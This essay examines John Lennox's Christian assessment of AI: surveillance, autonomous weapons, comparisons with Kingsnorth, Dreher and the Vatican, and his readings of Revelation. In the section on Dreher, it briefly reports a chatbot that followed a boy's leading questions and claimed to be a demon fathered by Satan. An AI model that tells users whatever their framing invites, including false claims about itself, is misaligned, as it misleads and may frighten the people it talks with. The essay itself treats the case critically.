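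Lennox considers all this a "much greater danger" than machines that outsmart people. He told Mind Matters in 2020 that the danger comes from narrow AI already in use, and that the West has the same equipment, though not yet under central control. He also gave a religious reason for his concern, telling Reese that surveillance can invade the space God has given people and lead them to do what the state requires instead of following their consciences.

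The first reason shows that surveillance is urgent but not that it is the greater danger, because a threat that hasn't arrived may be larger. Lennox has also since weakened one of his reasons for discounting superintelligence, the supposed need for consciousness. The religious reason is harder to answer, because people who know they are being watched may stop saying what they believe, even if nobody arrests them.

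His "not yet" about the West also needs updating. In 2022 he had read that the British police wanted facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the street and compared them with lists of wanted people. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned social scoring and, with exceptions for serious crimes, live facial recognition by police in public places.

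### Weapons: a harder case than cars

Lennox says much less about weapons. In a 2022 talk transcribed by Mind Matters, he follows his story of the old lady and the bus queue by saying that autonomous weapons are "even more difficult", then moves on to smartphones. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that they were another huge area, without elaborating. The Gospel Coalition's review criticized the first edition for mentioning weaponry but lacking the space to deal with it. In his own summary of the second edition, Lennox says that such weapons raise numerous ethical dilemmas and need urgent attention. ChinaSource's review of that edition, *A Guide to Hope and Wisdom in the Age of AI* (2025), lists unethical warfare among the dangers that he traces to fallen human nature. None of these passages explains why weapons are harder than cars or what a machine should be forbidden to attack.

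A car company can judge its cars by how few crashes they have, but an army needs a weapon that kills the right people. Under the laws of war, attackers must tell fighters from civilians and spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. Recognising that someone is trying to surrender is much harder than recognising a pedestrian. Attackers must also hold back if the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

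Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer who interviewed Lennox for *2084 vs 1984* and directs the centre that publishes Mind Matters, supports building such weapons. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020) argues that China, Russia and Iran are pursuing military AI and that no treaty will stop them, so America must develop it too. He thinks fear of a powerful weapon can prevent a war, and credits Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme with helping to bring down the Soviet Union. He also expects better aim to spare civilians. He wants people to supervise the weapons wherever possible, but says this can't always be done, because two swarms of drones may fight in milliseconds, an enemy may jam the radio link, and radio hardly works under water.

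His point about aim has some support. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes systems that look for civilians near a target and can pause an attack if they find any. But a human commander can use the same warnings, so better aim is a reason to give soldiers AI but not to take the decision away from them. A weapon can also fall far short of its reputation. Marks cites the Norden bombsight of the Second World War as an early success, though he admits that people dispute its accuracy. After the war, an official American survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed within 1,000 feet of them.

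Lennox could find most of a reply in Marks's book. Marks concedes that programmers can't think of everything and that the number of situations a weapon may meet can grow exponentially as it becomes more complex. If ten conditions can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations to test, and with twenty there are more than a million. He also points out that engineers have far fewer chances to test weapons in war than to test cars on roads, and that an enemy will search for the case nobody tested. He holds the programmer and the user responsible, but if something goes wrong without anyone being careless or stupid, he considers it an accident. Lennox could answer that a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it will sometimes kill the wrong people has accepted those deaths and should answer for them. That would fit Lennox's view that a machine's values are those of the people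 who made it.

Lennox could also accept Marks's most convincing cases, in which machines destroy other machines, as when a ship's computer shoots down incoming missiles or drones fight drones. A rule against letting machines select human targets would still allow such defences. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such a rule in 2021, along with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

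There is historical evidence both for and against Marks's claim that bans don't work. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the treaty against landmines, which suggests that countries may want a weapon back when they feel threatened.

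Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that covers particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Their group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, with a review conference due that November. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee in favour of finishing that work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force in late 2026. Any agreement will bind only the countries that ratify it, so the United States, Russia and China, whose weapons matter most, could stay outside it.

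## How Lennox's balance compares with other Christian responses

Lennox doubts that international rules for AI can work on their own. In 2020 he told Reese that he welcomed boards and lists of ethical principles, but that results at the international level depend on who has the most power. He argued that power will also determine what people believe unless they accept moral principles that stand above any government. So he looks to the people who build and use the technology, and he explains why with a comparison he has repeated for at least six years.

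Lennox compares narrow AI to a sharp knife, which can be used for surgery or murder. Banning knives would prevent life-saving operations, but ignoring the murders would be just as foolish, so people should keep the knife and govern its use. Governing it well requires ethics, which Lennox believes Christianity can supply. He therefore encourages scientifically minded Christians to go into computing, where they can do good work and "sit credibly at the table" with colleagues who don't share their faith.

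Lennox aims partly to reassure people. He told Mind Matters that he wanted to demystify the good side of AI so that they, and Christians in particular, would not fear it. He was still arguing for balance in September 2026 at Sing!, a Christian conference run by the hymn writers Keith and Kristyn Getty. According to Klett in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*, he said there that Christians should not divide into "tech optimists and tech pessimists" because they have to see both possibilities at once. He praised AI's uses in medicine and in translating the Bible into difficult languages, and called for serious believers to work in AI research.

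### Harm without a murderer

Some of his own examples fit the knife analogy very well. In one, a bad actor misused AI as a tool to impersonate him. Lennox described the case in CBC's *Communicating Truth in an Age of AI and Deception* (2026), an interview for a conference of Christian broadcasters. A missionary had written to him, wanting to publish one of his talks as a booklet, but Lennox had never given the talk. It came from Lennox Logic, a website where somebody had posted AI-generated talks by a fake Lennox and attracted more than seven thousand followers. Google took the site down, and two similar ones appeared almost at once.

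His complaints about reading and thinking don't depend on anyone intending harm. At Sing! he blamed large language models for a rapid decline in reading among young people, who ask why they should bother when a machine can answer immediately. He fears that they will stop reading the Bible too. He told the broadcasters that AI is making people lazy. A pupil who asks a chatbot for a summary means no harm, and the company that built it may mean none either. The knife comparison doesn't help here, because a knife doesn't change the surgeon or the murderer who uses it.

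Lennox begins the second edition by quoting the American media critic Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992), as Gollmer (2026) notes in *Review of John C. Lennox’s Book 2084 and the AI Revolution*. Postman argues that new technologies alter what people think about, the symbols they think with and the communities in which their thoughts develop. Lennox concludes that technologies alter "the way in which we perceive reality". One of Postman's examples in that book is the mechanical clock. Benedictine monks wanted it so that they could pray at regular hours, and merchants and manufacturers later used it to regulate the working day. Nobody misused the clock, and the monks' devotion gave them no control over its later effects. This is a difficulty for Lennox, whose remedy is to have more Christians developing technology.

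In the February 2026 webinar that The Singju Post transcribed, Lennox conceded that AI is a neutral tool only in a sense, because AI systems and their operators are so closely linked that one shouldn't drive "too big a wedge" between them. He still blamed people, since a machine is not a moral being. This helps us assign blame for a deepfake, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody intended.

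It is uncertain whether AI is causing the decline in reading. A 2025 study in *iScience* found that the share of Americans who read for pleasure on an average day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so nearly all of that fall had other causes. The timing in Britain fits Lennox's view better. The National Literacy Trust, a charity, found that 43% of 8- to 18-year-olds enjoyed reading in their free time in 2023 and only 33% in 2025. But those children also had smartphones, and the survey can't separate the two influences. Lennox also told the broadcasters that research from MIT and Oxford shows ten minutes of AI use a day is undoing people's capacity to think properly. It is safer to say, as he admitted in the same answer, that constant use has not been studied enough.

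### Kingsnorth, Dreher and the demonic

Lennox told the Sing! audience that AI is a sharp knife "like all other technology". The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, disagrees. In an interview with Amelink (*Paul Kingsnorth*), he says that AI is "not just another technology" but part of what he calls the Machine, a harmful combination of technology, capitalism and people's loss of their cultural roots. His response is alarmist because it treats AI as essentially a threat and gives its benefits little or no weight.

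In *Rage Against the Machine*, Kingsnorth calls the internet and its consequences a disaster for the human race. He admits that this is an extreme statement and says he won't try to prove it, asking instead what force lies behind the screens. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes his reasoning that Christians believe in demons that try to draw people away from God, and that these demons will show themselves in the material world through technology because it is the best way to get people's attention. The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025) adds in his support that the engineers admit they don't fully understand what they have built.

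A Christian can accept that demons exist and still reject the conclusion. Printing, radio and television were each very good at getting attention in their day, so the argument would count equally against the printed Bible. Engineers' inability to fully explain how a network reaches its answers isn't evidence of a spirit either.

Kingsnorth has a better argument that doesn't depend on demons. Aging with Dignity's *Four Big Questions About the Internet and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes his claim that every culture has a throne at its heart and that someone will always sit on it, because people are religious by nature. Lennox made almost the same argument in the February webinar, warning that people who don't find the true God will worship a false one, and that AI seems to be everywhere and know everything. He went too far in calling AI worship a rapidly growing Silicon Valley religion.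 The best-known AI church, Way of the Future, closed at the end of 2020, and its founder, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, announced its revival in 2023 with a following of a couple of thousand.

According to Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, Kingsnorth believes the Antichrist is the Machine, a system that began with the enclosure of common land and now encloses more and more of human life. Lennox expects the Antichrist to be a human ruler, though he thinks the biblical imagery also describes empires. Kingsnorth therefore recommends a kind of digital asceticism, in which people decide which technologies to refuse and keep to that limit. This may protect the person who refuses, but it won't change the software his bank or hospital uses, whereas Lennox's Christian engineer might change it.

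The American writer Rod Dreher has argued that chatbots are a conduit to real demons, according to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025). In 2023 he examined a video in which a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. The boy asked whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually replied that it was a nice demon whose father was Satan.

This is poor evidence, because the boy had suggested the answer. A language model's training text includes horror stories, and the model tends to continue in the direction the user sets, so one would expect the same reply with no demon involved. Lennox's view that machines simulate conversation without understanding it is a good answer to Dreher. Lennox can hold this view without denying that demons exist, and he doesn't deny it. He said in the webinar that Satan will give the coming world ruler his power.

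### Evangelicals and popes

Most formal church statements on AI take a position like Lennox's. In April 2019, a year before his first edition, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. In each of its twelve articles, which cover subjects including medicine, work, privacy and war, the signatories affirm some claims and deny others. They welcome medical AI as an expression of God's grace and say Christians need not fear the future, but they deny that the use of AI is morally neutral.

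The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) likewise accepts that people can direct AI to good or bad ends, and adds that technological products reflect the worldview of those who develop, own, use and regulate them. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that whether a simple tool such as a knife does good depends only on the person using it, whereas AI can adapt to its task and make choices independent of that person. This is a serious objection to Lennox's comparison of AI to a knife, and Lennox himself now says that AI is showing signs of agency.

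Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that many of the right ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). Lennox puts more weight on getting people with the right principles into the laboratories.

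That remedy looks too small given his own fears. In June 2026 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that powerful people will agree that AI needs ethical control but insist on continuing the research "to make it safe for you". Mbah reports in *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI* that Lennox called this a potential "colossal power grab". A believer who joins such a company to make AI safer has accepted much the same reasoning. She may improve the product, but her conscience doesn't bind her employer as a law would. Christians in the field also want different things. Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while Robert J. Marks, a Christian engineer, wants America to build them. The Pope's institutions also have the weakness Lennox pointed out to Reese, that a powerful country can ignore them.

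### How far the balance tilts

A reader who opened the second edition expecting equal space for benefits and harms would be surprised. These are the lengths of the relevant chapters in the Romanian translation, from the contents page in Lennox:

| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| 6. Narrow AI: is the future bright? | 20 |
| 7. Narrow AI: perhaps not so bright after all? | 45 |
| 8. Privacy and big data | 45 |
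| 9. Virtual reality and the metaverse | 18 |
| 10. Upgrading humans | 26 |
| 11. Artificial general intelligence: is the future dark? | 30 |
| 15–17. The return of Christ, Revelation and the end times | 59 |

The bright chapter takes up less than a fifth of the 110 pages in chapters 6 to 8, and the three chapters on prophecy are together almost three times as long. Barczi noticed the same imbalance in his review for the Center for Pastor Theologians. He gives one example of a clear benefit, the prediction of protein structures, and describes the catalogue of risks as "far more overwhelming". The risks he lists range from the labour market to AI versions of dead relatives. He also points out a harm that Lennox omits, AI's vast energy consumption.

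The space Lennox gives to benefits and harms is a crude measure of his opinion, though. A medicine leaflet says far more about side effects than benefits, but the people who write it still think patients should take the medicine. Part of Chapter 7 also explains how large language models work, which is neither praise nor criticism. In endorsements printed in the Romanian edition, Frank Turek, a Christian author and speaker, says the book strikes the right balance between benefits and dangers, while Jeremy Gibbons, an Oxford computer scientist whom Lennox thanks in the preface, calls it a powerful warning.

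Reviewers did not find Lennox alarmist. Gollmer, writing in May 2026, says he is "not a doomsayer", and Muehlenberg calls him neither a Luddite nor a utopian. Lennox's own remarks support this view, since he praised AI's medical uses in all four of the 2026 interviews and talks cited here, from the February webinar to Sing! in September.

But Lennox uses much stronger language about the dangers than about the benefits. In Christian Today's *John Lennox warns of dangers of AI in the wrong hands*, he says that AI is "no innocent little thing", that it greatly helps totalitarian governments and that alarmist views of it "may be partially justified". He told the broadcasters that AI is the greatest spreader of deception known, and that "tell lies" is the proper term for what people politely call hallucination. But lying requires an intention to deceive, and he holds that no machine can have one.

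Lennox gives readers less practical guidance than either the warnings or the praise might suggest. The Gospel Coalition's complaint about weapons in the first edition was part of a broader criticism that the book concentrates on the philosophical basis of ethics and leaves too little room for specific moral problems. The second edition partly answers this with its chapter on ethics, which covers guidelines for robots and the Asilomar principles, a list that AI researchers and others drew up in 2017. But Lennox rarely shows how a Christian principle would change a particular decision, though he could. For example, he told Bartlett that people are in danger of treating machines as conscious beings, and it follows that an engineer working on a companion chatbot should refuse to let it tell a lonely user that it missed him.

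### The bracelet and the mark of the beast

Lennox differs most from the other balanced Christian statements in the book's last chapters, which deal with the return of Christ and the Book of Revelation. In Revelation 13, a beast forces everyone to worship an image that can speak, and nobody may buy or sell without a mark on the right hand or forehead. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a world government that makes everyone wear a security bracelet, which records where they go and what they say and can inject a lethal poison. Lennox asks why people who take Tegmark's scenario seriously should not also take the Bible's seriously. He put this to readers of *The Times*, according to en's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025), asking about Revelation 13, "Could this be a diabolical AI system?" On this subject he sounds closer to Dreher than he does when he compares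 AI to a sharp knife.

Tegmark's scenario does resemble Revelation, but the resemblance proves little. Tegmark offers the bracelet as one of many possible futures, so taking it seriously means only agreeing that it could happen. Western writers have borrowed from Revelation for centuries, so it is hard to treat a modern story of world tyranny as independent support. Any tyrant who wanted total control would also try to control trade. Lennox himself says that Christians who died for refusing to worship the Roman emperor were already facing the beast. If the description fits Rome as well as a future AI state, the resemblance can't show that the prophecy is about AI.

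Lennox told Reese that he was "very cautious" about linking AI to prophecy, and in the 2026 webinar he said that people who try to pin everything down have done great damage to Revelation's reputation. But he was less cautious elsewhere in the webinar, saying that Tegmark's scenario is "exactly what Revelation is talking about" before softening this to a reasonable reading. His website, which carries the Forum of Christian Leaders interview, uses less restrained language, advertising an "explosive intersection" of AI, prophecy and the Antichrist. Barczi, who expects readers to disagree over details, did not find the book's treatment overly reductive. *Antiqua et Nova* also cites Revelation 13, but only in passing, noting that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it appears to speak.

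Prophecy ministries have noticed Lennox's warnings. On June 22, 2026, Endtime Ministries' *Oxford Scholar Warns of AI’s Spiritual and Societal Risks* summarised a newspaper interview with him and added a "prophetic perspective". It linked AI to Daniel 12:4, which says that knowledge will increase in the time of the end, and cited estimates that human knowledge now doubles in days or even hours. The ministry also reported his view that AI is not inherently evil and told readers that prophecy gives them no reason to fear technology. But it matched a verse to a doubling rate, which is the kind of pinning down Lennox warned against in February.
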